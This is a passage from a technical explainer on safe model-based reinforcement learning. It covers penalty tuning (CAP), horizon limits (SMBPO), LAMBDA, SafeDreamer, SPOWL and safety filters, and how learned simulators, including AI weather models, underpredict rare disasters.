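Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $K$ is the number of training episodes. Ma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that satisfies the inflated limit during training also satisfies the real one. This is stronger than a guarantee for the final policy alone, which matters because a robot can do damage while it is still learning.

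The penalty may be so large that no plan satisfies the safety constraints. The test grid has 64 cells and four actions, or 256 state-action pairs. The planner collects 500 samples in each of 30 rounds, so it tries each pair about 59 times on average. With δ at 0.05, the formula gives a $u$ of about 1.35 for a pair tried that often, although a total variation distance can never exceed 1. Lowering $u$ to 0.01 would take more than a million tries of that pair. Every action carries the penalty, so the planner cannot avoid it by choosing a cautious route.

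### Adjusting the penalty after each episode

CAP therefore replaces the formula with a penalty of $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, or κ times an ensemble's uncertainty estimate in larger problems, and adjusts κ from the real cost:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \kappa + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - C)\big)$$

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. After each episode, κ rises if the policy's real cost was over the limit and falls if it was under. For the first episode on the grid, CAP starts at $\kappa = 10$ and halves it until at least one plan meets the limit. The resulting κ depends on which plans remain available, not on how wrong the model is, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

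Ma and colleagues tested CAP on 100 randomly generated grids in which the agent slipped in a random direction 20% of the time. Of the 30 policies in each run, about 10 broke the limit with no penalty, and an average of 0.7 broke it with κ fixed at 0.1. With the adjustable κ, no policy broke the limit in any of the 100 runs, and the final return was higher than with any fixed positive κ (0.494 against at most 0.468). An adjustable κ works well here because the right value differs between grids.

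The larger tests were half-cheetah and a car-racing game with images as input. In the racing game, the cost was 1 for every step on which a wheel skidded, and the limit was zero. Training lasted 100 episodes for half-cheetah and 200 for car racing.

| κ | Half-cheetah return | Cost (limit 152) | Episodes over limit | Racing return | Cost (limit 0) | Episodes over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
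| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Adjusted | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |

A fixed κ of 1 led to fewer violations than the adjusted κ in both tasks, so the adjustment mainly improved reward. It also removed the need to find a good value by trial and error, which matters because κ = 0.1 produced 70 violations on half-cheetah. CAP was far safer than PPO-Lagrangian, a standard model-free method, which needed 1,000 episodes to reach about the same half-cheetah return and broke the limit in 108 of them.

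κ rises only after a real violation. If the ravine robot's limit is one fall in 100 crossings, each safe crossing lowers κ by 0.01α and each fall raises it by 0.99α, so 99 safe crossings cancel one fall. On average, κ stops changing when the robot falls exactly once in 100 crossings, so the controller steers the robot towards the limit rather than keeping it below. With a limit of zero, safe episodes no longer lower κ, but it still rises only after a violation.

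The controller gets almost no feedback about rare disasters. In large problems, CAP measures the real cost from a single episode. A disaster that happens once in 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 100, and if the cost limit is positive, κ keeps falling during that time. A robot that learns from a fixed dataset gets no feedback on real cost before deployment.

### The horizon dilemma

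Even an accurate model and a well-chosen penalty fail if the rollout ends before the disaster. Suppose the robot drives towards the ravine at its top speed of 2 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by half a metre per second each second, so it needs 4 metres to stop. At 3.5 metres from the edge, it can't avoid falling. But a 15-step rollout lasts 1.5 seconds and covers at most 3 metres, so every plan has a predicted cost of zero.

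The rollout has to cover the whole 40-step stop to check in time whether braking will be enough. But longer rollouts accumulate more error. If the model is off by 0.1 centimetres per step and existing errors grow by 5% per step, the predicted position is wrong by up to 2 centimetres after 15 steps and 12 centimetres after 40. On the bridge, 12 centimetres is more than the distance to the edge.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state *irrecoverable* if it is not itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. They assume that the violation always follows within $H^*$ steps, where $H^*$ is 40 for the braking robot. This lets them calculate how large the penalty for a violation must be. Their method, SMBPO, treats a violation as a state that the agent never leaves, with a penalty of $C$ at every step from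 then on.

The best that can happen after an irrecoverable mistake is the maximum reward for $H^*$ steps, followed by the penalty forever. The worst that can happen on a safe route is the minimum reward forever. Multiplying both totals by $1-\gamma$ gives the condition under which the safe route always scores higher:

$$(1-\gamma^{H^*})\,r_{\max} - \gamma^{H^*}\,C < r_{\min}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

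With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty $C$ must exceed 0.5 if the disaster can take 40 steps to occur, and 151 if it can take 500. Discounting reduces the weight of later penalties, so a disaster that takes longer to occur requires a much larger $C$.

This result assumes that the agent knows the true dynamics. For a learned model, Thomas and colleagues replace the single predicted next state with a set that must contain the real one, and the agent plans for the worst member of the set. If some action still has a value of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ or more under this pessimistic calculation, the highest-valued action is safe. Far from the data, however, the set may need to be so large that no action qualifies, as with CAP's theoretical penalty. The proof doesn't cover the algorithm they tested, which averages over an ensemble because planning for the worst prediction was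 too conservative and hurt exploration.

The tested version extends model-based policy optimization and uses 10-step rollouts, which worked slightly better than 5-step ones. On four simulated robots (a hopper, the half-cheetah, an ant and a humanoid), it earned returns similar to or higher than those of four model-free safety methods, with a fraction of their violations. A violation is a fall in three of the tasks, and the half-cheetah's head touching the ground in the fourth. These tasks probably suit short rollouts, since a robot that has lost its balance usually hits the ground soon afterwards.

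### Estimating cost beyond the rollout: LAMBDA

A *cost critic* is a learned estimate of future cost. The planner can add it at the end of a short rollout, just as it adds a value estimate for reward, so that the score accounts for later disasters without a longer simulation. But the critic learns from the same model and data, so it can underestimate the cost of a state that leads to a disaster missing from the data.

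LAMBDA, which As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, designed for robots that see through a camera, combines critics with uncertainty about the model. Each update of the policy works as follows:

1. Draw five versions of the world model from an approximate distribution over its parameters.
2. Simulate 15 steps of the current policy in each version, and add the critics' estimates of later reward and cost.
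3. Use the highest of the five reward estimates and the highest of the five cost estimates.
4. Improve the policy with a Lagrangian method.

If the versions of the learned model predict costs of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, the agent plans for a cost of 3. If they predict rewards of 50, 55, 60, 65 and 90, it plans for a reward of 90. The optimistic reward encourages the agent to explore, while the pessimistic cost is meant to keep exploration within the cost limit.

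As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot pursues goals while avoiding hazards. The cost limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

| Task | Return after training | Cost after training | Average cost per 1,000 steps during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reach goals | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 |
| Same, with more hazards | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 |
| Car, reach goals | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 |
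| Simple robot, push a box | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 |
| Simple robot, press buttons | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 |
| Four-legged robot, reach goals | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 |

After training, LAMBDA met the limit on all six tasks, which none of the three model-free methods in the comparison did. During training, its average cost was above 25 on five of the six tasks, and As and colleagues call safety during learning an open question. Using an average over five models instead of the highest estimates made the policies less safe and lowered their reward, which supports keeping the pessimistic cost estimate separate from the reward estimate.

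On the box task, LAMBDA stayed under the limit but hardly ever moved the box to the goal. The box hid the goal from the camera, and when As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task. Hidden objects can also make a cost estimate wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a robot whose internal state loses the position of an obstacle that is out of sight. The model then predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and delays in carrying out the commands may leave too little time to stop.

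An agent that becomes safer during training meets fewer unsafe states, so its cost model is trained on fewer examples of them. As and colleagues compensate by giving the unsafe examples more weight in training, but reweighting provides no data on hazards the agent has never encountered.

### SafeDreamer: aiming for almost no cost

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) sets the cost limit at 2 per episode instead of 25. It builds on DreamerV3 and compares three ways of using its latent world model. The first plans with the constrained cross-entropy method at every step. The second uses the same planner but adds a Lagrangian penalty on the cost critic's estimate, to account for hazards beyond the 15-step horizon. The third trains a policy in the background with a Lagrangian method, which is faster when the robot acts.

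The planner estimates the cost of a whole episode by multiplying the average cost per step in a 15-step rollout by the episode's length. For an episode of 1,000 steps, a limit of 2 allows an average cost of 0.002 per step, or 0.03 over the rollout, so almost any predicted contact rules out a plan. Huang and colleagues set the limit above zero because the cost model can predict a very small positive cost even in a safe state, and a zero limit might make the planner reject every plan. The nonzero limit allows for these false alarms, but it does not help with hazards to which the model assigns no cost.

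On five camera-based tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, the background version earned about the same reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. Huang and colleagues had lowered LAMBDA's limit to 2, so its looser original limit does not explain the difference. In a car-racing game, SafeDreamer scored 763 with a cost of 0.04, while DreamerV3, which ignores cost, scored 775 with a cost of 580. In a driving simulator, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten test drives on the road it had trained on, with an average cost of 2.2. Ten successes give little evidence about rare failures, since a system that failed 26% of the time would still succeed ten times in a row about once in 20 tries.

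Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that used the true simulator instead of a learned model, with the same 15-step horizon and no cost critic. It struggled to stay safe in the button task, where obstacles move, which they attribute to the missing critic and the limited horizon. Weak search may also have contributed, since the planner compared only 150 candidate plans, against 500 for SafeDreamer. Still, the result suggests that perfect dynamics don't solve the horizon dilemma. The size of the learned model's latent state and the training term for reconstructing observations also greatly affected how far SafeDreamer could reduce cost.

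### SPOWL: choosing between a plan and a policy

SafeDreamer applies one fixed limit throughout training. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, found it hard to choose such a limit, whichever way the planner estimates cost. If the planner counts only the predicted cost within a three-step rollout, it detects hazards late. A limit of 1 per rollout could allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode, while the very small limits needed for safety greatly reduced reward. If the planner adds the critic's estimate of later cost, the estimates start high because the early policy is unsafe. A low limit then blocks nearly all exploration until the estimates fall.

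Their system, SPOWL, compares plans with a policy instead of a fixed limit. It trains the policy with a Lagrangian method and uses a learned latent model for planning. At every step it does the following:

1. Simulate several three-step sequences chosen by the policy, and average their estimated reward and cost, including the critics' estimates of what follows.
2. Search for other sequences with at least that much reward and no more than that cost.
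3. Compare the first action of the resulting plan with the policy's own action, using the learned reward and cost critics.
4. Execute the planned action if it is no worse on either measure. Otherwise, execute the policy's action.

The limit tightens automatically as the policy gets safer. The plan supplied more than 60% of the actions. Planning alone worked well where the dynamics were simple, while the policy alone learned faster on a four-legged robot, whose movements are harder to predict. SPOWL, which combines the two, earned more reward than either alone on most tasks.

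The table compares SPOWL with SafeDreamer and TD-MPC2. SPOWL is based on TD-MPC2, a planner that ignores cost. All three used numerical sensor readings instead of images and trained for 5 million steps.

| Task | SPOWL return | SPOWL cost | SafeDreamer return | SafeDreamer cost | TD-MPC2 return | TD-MPC2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reach goals | 26.9 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 27.5 | 52.3 |
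| Same, with more hazards | 13.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0 | 27.4 | 179.0 |
| Simple robot, press buttons | 10.0 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 33.4 | 103.3 |
| Four-legged robot, reach goals | 19.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0 | 27.9 | 72.6 |

SafeDreamer's zeros come with little reward, and a robot that hardly does its task seldom hits anything. Huang and colleagues report high rewards at almost no safety cost on camera images, so the comparison probably reflects how well each system suits this type of input as much as its approach to safety. On a simulated ant, SafeDreamer could not start collecting data because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and the ant's may end earlier.

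SPOWL compares the plan with the policy, so a dangerous policy sets a loose standard for the plan. The critics used in the comparison can also make the same error about both actions. If the cost critic assigns no cost to an icy stretch, neither the plan nor the policy looks dangerous there. The optimizer's curse further favours the plan, because the planner searched for high estimated reward and the policy's action did not come from such a search. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL may violate safety constraints early in training and leave this problem to future work.

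### Filters that override unsafe actions

A *safety filter* leaves an existing policy in charge and replaces an action only when it would make a failure unavoidable. In a latent world model, the filter can learn a value $V$ for each internal state $z$:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $f$ is the model's predicted next state and $\ell$ is the margin to failure, for example the distance to the edge, which turns negative after a fall. $V$ is the smallest margin the robot will have along its best available future. For the braking robot, $V$ turns negative once the edge is less than 4 metres away. The filter rejects any action that leads to a state with negative $V$ and substitutes the action that leads to the highest $V$. It needs no fixed rollout length because each state's $V$ is computed from the $V$ of the states that can follow it. It needs an accurate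 model, though, since a few wrongly predicted transitions can make $V$ positive in a state where failure is unavoidable.

Junwon Seo and colleagues proposed a version in 2025 that also guards against hazards missing from the training data. It treats a transition as a failure if the model's epistemic uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold. The filter then steers the robot away from unfamiliar states before it reaches them, much as MOReL assigns a bad outcome to unknown states during training. Seo's team set the threshold with *conformal prediction*, a method that calibrates it on held-out data. A threshold at the 95th percentile, for example, raises a false alarm on about 5% of familiar transitions.

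Calibration on familiar data does not measure how many unfamiliar dangers exceed the cutoff, and the filter misses those dangers if the networks agree about them. False alarms matter more for a filter that runs constantly. If each transition independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a 100-step crossing would have about a 99% chance of at least one.

### A risk measure over possible environments

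LAMBDA plans for the highest cost among its sampled models, while SMBPO averages over its ensemble. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) allows choices in between. Its method assumes a distribution over transition models and applies a *coherent distortion risk measure*, such as CVaR, which reweights outcomes by rank and gives more weight to bad ones.

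Suppose five equally likely models of the bridge predict a 0%, 0%, 1%, 2% and 7% chance of a fall, and the limit is 3%. The bridge passes if the constraint uses the average prediction, 2%, but fails if it uses the highest, 7%. It also fails with CVaR at level 0.4, which averages the two worst predictions to give 4.5%. If the designer chose a level of 0.8, CVaR would average the worst four to give 2.5%, and the bridge would pass.

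Queeney and Benosman prove that their approach is equivalent to a type of robust planning in which the policy must meet its constraints under the worst distribution in a set. Earlier robust methods in deep reinforcement learning usually find that worst case through *minimax* training, in which an adversary changes the environment while the policy adapts. A risk measure such as CVaR makes the adversary unnecessary because it already equals the worst average that reweighting the distribution within a fixed limit can produce.

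Queeney and Benosman's implementation learns no dynamics model and needs ordinary data from a single training environment. On continuous control tasks with safety constraints, they report robust performance and safety across a range of altered test environments. The method addresses a change between training and deployment, not errors in a learned simulator, so these results do not show how it would perform with an ensemble fitted to scarce data. It also depends on which environments the distribution includes, because reweighting them cannot add a danger that none of them contains.

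## Why learned simulators mispredict rare events

Models learned from ordinary experience leave out many dangers. The data may contain few or no failures, and the training loss gives little weight to any it does contain. The form of the model's output can also distort the tail of the predicted distribution, and the sensors may not register what causes a failure.

### What a record without failures can prove

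Suppose the ravine robot has crossed the bridge 300 times without falling. If each crossing independently ends in a fall with probability $p$, the chance of 300 safe crossings is $(1-p)^{300}$. That is 4.9% for a fall rate of 1%, so a bridge with this rate could still produce a clean record about one time in twenty. For $n$ trials, the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence solves

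$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

A model fitted to those 300 crossings might simulate a million more without a fall. The same formula then gives a limit of 3 in a million on the rate at which the model predicts falls. The limit on the real fall rate is still 1%, more than 3,000 times higher, because the simulated crossings contain no new observations of the bridge.

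A planner that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes needs more crossings without a fall. A safe crossing of the bridge returns 90, a fall returns −100 and the path returns 60. To be 95% confident that the bridge's mean return is at least 60, the designer needs 18 crossings without a fall. To be equally confident that its CVaR is at least 60, the designer needs 189 at level 0.1 and about 1,900 at level 0.01.

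These numbers are valid only if the trials were independent and took place under the conditions the robot will meet later. If the robot made its 300 crossings on ten days, and the danger is ice that lasts all day, there were only ten independent trials. Ice could then be present on as many as 26% of days. The bound also doesn't apply to a planner that crosses faster than the robot did when it collected the data.

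### How the training loss and the output format distort the tail

Even if the training data contain failures, the model may fit them poorly. Suppose a million recorded steps include ten slips, each of which moves the robot 30 centimetres sideways. A network that predicts no slips has a total squared error of 9,000 square centimetres on those ten steps. Reducing the squared error on every ordinary step by 0.01 square centimetres would lower the total by almost 10,000, so a network without the capacity to do both gets a lower loss by improving the ordinary steps.

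More data would also not change the fact that the single prediction that minimizes squared error is the average outcome. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) explains this effect of squared error for weather forecasts. If the robot slips 30 centimetres on one step in 100 and otherwise stays in place, the prediction that minimizes squared error is a drift of 0.3 centimetres. That drift never happens, and predicting it leaves the simulated robot safely in the middle of the bridge.

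A model that predicts a distribution avoids this averaging, but its estimates of rare events then depend on the shape of that distribution. A Gaussian often gives a distant disaster almost no probability, as in the earlier example of the edge ten standard deviations away. It can also give probability to a disaster that cannot happen. Suppose a groove in the planks keeps the robot within 8 centimetres of the centre, with every position equally likely, and the edges are 10 centimetres from the centre. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation puts 3% of its probability past the edges, where the robot cannot go.

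Wessel and colleagues used Gaussian distributions to correct a physics-based forecast, and only 72 heat records occurred for every 100 that the corrected forecast predicted. They suggest that the Gaussian's tail is too heavy for temperature records.

### Causes the sensors do not register

Suppose the planks are wet on one day in ten. The robot falls on 20% of wet crossings and never on dry ones, but it has no sensor for moisture. With enough data, the model correctly learns that 2% of all crossings end in a fall. That rate is too high on dry days and ten times too low on wet ones.

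| Planner | Without a moisture sensor | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the mean | Bridge every day; averages 86.2 and falls on 2% of crossings | Bridge on dry days, path on wet; averages 87 and never falls |
| Maximizes CVaR at level 0.1 | Path every day; averages 60 | Bridge on dry days, path on wet; averages 87 and never falls |

Without the sensor, the risk-averse planner scores 27 points lower per trip, even though its model is perfectly calibrated over the year. The missing information looks like ordinary randomness. The members of an ensemble trained on many crossings would all predict 2%, so an uncertainty penalty would not detect the problem.

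Adding a sensor helps only if the model keeps the sensor's information, and a compressed internal state may lose it. Wang and colleagues warn that models that track individual objects may also miss rare or hidden ones.

### Dangerous actions in driving models

Human drivers rarely steer off the road, so a driving model trained on their recordings has little evidence about what happens when a car does. Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) report in *ReSim* that such models predict safe but inaccurate futures. An earlier model called Vista, for example, did not follow a command that should have taken the car off the road. A planner using Vista would get a safe prediction for a dangerous plan.

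Yang and colleagues added failures to the training data using CARLA, a driving simulator in which crashes do no harm. An expert program drove for one second, then another program took over for four seconds and made random turns, forced a lane change, or disabled the brakes and accelerated into the vehicle ahead. About half of the 88,000 CARLA clips were hazardous. The rest of the training data consisted of 85,000 clips of real driving with recorded actions and four million driving clips from online videos, so hazardous clips made up only about 1% of the total.

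Yang and colleagues used real recordings that ReSim had not trained on to measure how far the motion in the generated video departed from the path the model was told to follow. The difference was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim trained without the CARLA clips and 0.86 for ReSim trained with them. Real video scored 0.58, so the measurement itself has some error. These paths came from ordinary driving. For dangerous paths, the researchers asked people which model's videos looked more realistic and followed the path better, and ReSim got the most votes. This is weaker evidence, because the viewers could not compare the videos with what the real car would have done.

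ReSim was also used to choose between the plans of two driving policies in 300 difficult scenes where one policy succeeded and the other failed. It generated a video of each plan, and a second network scored the videos.

| How the plan was chosen | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Always the same policy | 47.7 or 47.2 |
| Vista's own score | 59.2 |
| Average of the two plans | 66.8 |
| ReSim without CARLA clips | 69.7 |
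| ReSim with CARLA clips | 74.1 |
| Perfect choice | 94.2 |

The simulated failures added 4.4 points, but the result was still 20 points short of a perfect choice. Some of the remaining errors may come from the scoring network, which learned only from CARLA's artificial images.

Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence about a model's predictions from evidence about plans, executed behaviour and long-term operation, and note that success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. The selection test gives evidence about plans, but it has only two candidates, so the optimizer's curse can have little effect.

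Evidence about general video models concerns only their predictions. The survey *World Models* concludes that they reproduce regularities such as falling objects and colliding bodies without enforcing physical laws. Yang and colleagues claim that driving models hallucinate badly when given unfamiliar actions, citing a 2024 study of video generation and physical laws by Kang and colleagues. According to *World Models*, it is an open question whether a model can learn how an environment works by passively watching video or must also act and observe the effects. The answer matters for planning, which requires predicting what would happen after actions that nobody in the video took.

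### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting allows cleaner tests because researchers can compare models against decades of records and good physics-based forecasts. The AI models below learned mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. These tests involve no planner, and a forecast does not change the weather, so the results show how models err before any search exploits the errors.

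A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained one version of the AI model FourCastNet on all the data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without any sample that contained a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above. A control version trained on as few samples as the second, but these included all the strong storms. Each version consisted of five separately trained networks, which the researchers tested on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

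Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centre, and Category 5 corresponds to less than about 970 hectopascals (hPa) in these data. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions fell below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first, with the pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days.

The pattern held across the 20 storms. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the reduced training data, the model predicted that it would weaken towards the range seen in training. A few runs did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

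The restricted version was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker storms and storm tracks, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. All five networks made the same mistake about Lee, so a penalty on ensemble disagreement would not have caught it either. A planner using such a model would wrongly treat the worst cases as safe.

Removing strong storms from a single ocean basin hurt predictions much less. The version trained without strong storms in the western Pacific predicted that all 13 tested storms there would intensify, and it performed about as well as the full version on 3 of them. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure remained in every training set but did not help, probably because they have a different physical mechanism. Similarly, data from slips on an icy path might help a robot's model predict slips on an icy bridge, but data from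 slips on loose gravel might not.

### Record heat and a disputed comparison

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested five AI models on events that broke the 1979–2017 record for their place and month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each location and time separately. Most of the AI models did better than the European weather centre's physics-based forecast, HRES, on average weather, but all did worse on records at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and understated the heat, cold and wind. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their forecasts were capped near the most extreme value in the training data.

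Even the best possible forecast would show part of this pattern. Suppose that for many days the evidence puts the temperature at 30 degrees, give or take 2, so the best single prediction is 30. On the days that reach 35, the forecast is 5 degrees too low, and the error is larger on hotter days. Zhang and colleagues therefore also selected events by the forecasts instead of the outcomes, and HRES still did better.

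Wessel and colleagues object that the comparison isn't like for like, because the AI models were trained on squared error and so predict an average, while HRES is a single simulated run that can contain an extreme. This explains well why the AI models predicted too few records. It explains their larger errors on records less well, because the random variation in a simulated run is independent of that in the real weather. On days selected because a record occurred, a random run from an accurate forecast would, on average, be too low by the same amount as the forecast's mean. HRES therefore probably had better information about those days, or a general tendency towards extremes.

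To avoid the problem, Wessel and colleagues compared whole distributions for heat on land in 2022. They tested two AI systems, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against the European centre's ensemble of 50 physics-based runs.

| Forecast | Heat records that occurred per 100 predicted | Records hotter than every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | 148 | 39–45% |
| Physics ensemble with Gaussian correction | 72 | 9–16% |
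| WeatherGen | 94–96 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 97 | 9–17% |

The AI ensembles clearly did better, so a learned model does not always have the lighter tail. But the size of their advantage depends on the reference data. At 5,778 weather stations, 50–52% of the records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. With ERA5 as the reference, the physics ensemble was better at predicting three days ahead whether a record would occur. The results cover one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues say this evidence does not rule out problems beyond the training data.

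Sun's results are compatible with this. Zhang and Wessel define records locally, so a temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Seville, and a model can learn from Seville's data. Zhang and colleagues note that the AI model GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because it resembled past extremes in other regions. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* studies that case. In their harshest test, Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical storms in every region from the training data. A robot's dataset without any falls is more like that test than like local records.

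Newer results for cyclones show that a model can predict some features of a rare event well and others poorly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested three AI ensembles on 178 cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted locations better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms compared in 2025. But it underestimated peak winds, for which the physics ensemble's average error was below 10%. Sun and colleagues point out that a storm's track depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

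*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) finds that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall, but not for sudden turns, which are rarely observed.

Some of the weakness may come from the training data. ERA5 itself underestimates cyclones' peak winds, and Chalumeau and colleagues found that the AI models' storm strengths stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on data with stronger winds. Summary scores can miss this underestimation. Around cyclones, the AI model GenCast scored better overall than FourCastNet 3 but underestimated peak winds by more.

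### Adding failures to the data

The most direct remedy is to collect failures where they do little harm. A robot can practise at low speed, on a safety line, or on a copy of the bridge laid on the ground. This is much faster than waiting for accidents, since showing that falls happen less than once in 10,000 crossings would take about 30,000 crossings without a fall.

Adding failures to the training data can also make a model overestimate how often they happen. Suppose slips happen on 0.1% of steps, but a designer adds enough recorded slips to make them 10% of the training data. A model calibrated on these data then predicts slips 100 times too often, and a risk-averse planner avoids the bridge unnecessarily. The designer can correct the predicted odds if the real slip rate is known, but with few or no recorded slips, the data only give an upper limit on that rate.

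The problem is smaller when the robot's own action causes the failure and the data record that action. The model can then learn what happens after a hard turn without having to learn how often drivers make one. Yang and colleagues always gave ReSim the car's path for CARLA clips, because the earlier frames alone do not show that a dangerous manoeuvre is coming. For ordinary driving clips, they hid the path half the time.

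A video model like ReSim learns by removing noise from corrupted clips. When the noise is low, it can do this by averaging neighbouring frames, without learning how things move. Yang and colleagues therefore raised the share of high-noise clips in training from a half to two-thirds, and report more consistent motion in the examples they show.

Training on records of past disasters, where they exist, can greatly improve a learned simulator's predictions. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which trains on a database of historical cyclones as well as global weather data. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size had an average advantage of at least a day over leading operational models. This suggests that better data can correct much of the weakness in earlier AI forecasts of storm strength. The system can also generate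 up to 1,000 scenarios instead of the usual 50. An outcome with a 1% chance is missing from 50 scenarios 61% of the time and almost never from 1,000. But generating more scenarios can't produce an outcome that the model gives zero probability.

If the record contains no suitable disaster, researchers can construct one. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started from Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which moved north over the Atlantic. They used gradient descent through a weather model to find small changes to the initial conditions that would produce a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm followed a track similar to Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They found similar results for four other hurricanes and suggest using such storms as training data. But because their search optimizes through a model,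 it can exploit the model's errors as a planner does, and no observation can show whether a storm that strong would really have formed.

### Physics-based components and steered simulation

A simulator with built-in physics can predict failures that are missing from its training data. A designer who knows where the bridge's edge is can program the simulator to make the robot fall whenever it crosses the edge, and let a network learn only how the wheels grip. The simulated robot can then fall even if no recorded robot ever did. Zhang and colleagues recommend such hybrids for weather, because physical equations can extrapolate beyond the record. In their tests, the errors of HRES, a physics-based model, stayed almost constant for cold records as the margin over the previous record grew.

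Physics-based models can still mispredict rare events, as the physics ensemble's missed heat records show. The choice of which physical law to add also matters. Winds and pressure in a real cyclone approximately balance, but Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance near the storm's centre, even in the version that trained on strong storms and predicted them fairly well. Enforcing the balance might therefore not be enough to fix the version that failed. Similarly, the robot could use the laws of motion to predict how it would move on ice, but it would still need other information to know whether the bridge is icy.

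If a trusted simulator exists but is slow, a learned model can help to find its rare events without replacing it. *Rare-event sampling* works as follows:

1. Start many runs in the trusted simulator, each with a weight of 1.
2. Pause them at intervals, and use the learned model to estimate which runs are heading for disaster.
3. Copy those runs and divide their weight among the copies. Drop some of the others at random, and raise the weight of the rest to compensate.
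4. Continue all the runs, with small random differences between copies.
5. Add up the weights of the runs that end in disaster, and divide by the number of runs at the start.

Suppose a fall requires three unlucky events in a row, each with a 1 in 10 chance. A thousand ordinary runs would produce one fall on average. With steered sampling, about 10 of 100 runs reach the first event, and the algorithm makes ten copies of each. It does the same after the second event. About 10 of the final 100 runs then fall, each with a weight of 0.01, so the estimated chance of a fall is 0.1/100, or 1 in 1,000. This method uses 300 partial runs and gives the designer about ten falls to study.

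The learned model only chooses which runs to copy, and the trusted simulator computes every step. Weights cancel out the effect of the choices, so a poor model makes the estimate noisier but leaves it correct on average. However, if the learned model misses the path to a disaster altogether, a small set of runs may contain no disasters, making the estimate zero.

*AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) pairs an AI emulator with PlaSim, a physics-based climate model. In Smart Cities Dive (2026), Sun argues more generally that a feedback loop between AI and physics-based models can improve predictions of rare events.

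A planner needs more simulator runs as the number of candidate plans grows, because each plan needs its own set. At 300 partial runs per plan, a search over 400 candidates needs 120,000 partial runs in every round. Searching with the learned model and checking only the few best plans in the trusted simulator is more practical. That check would catch a disaster the learned model omits, if the simulator includes the cause of that disaster.
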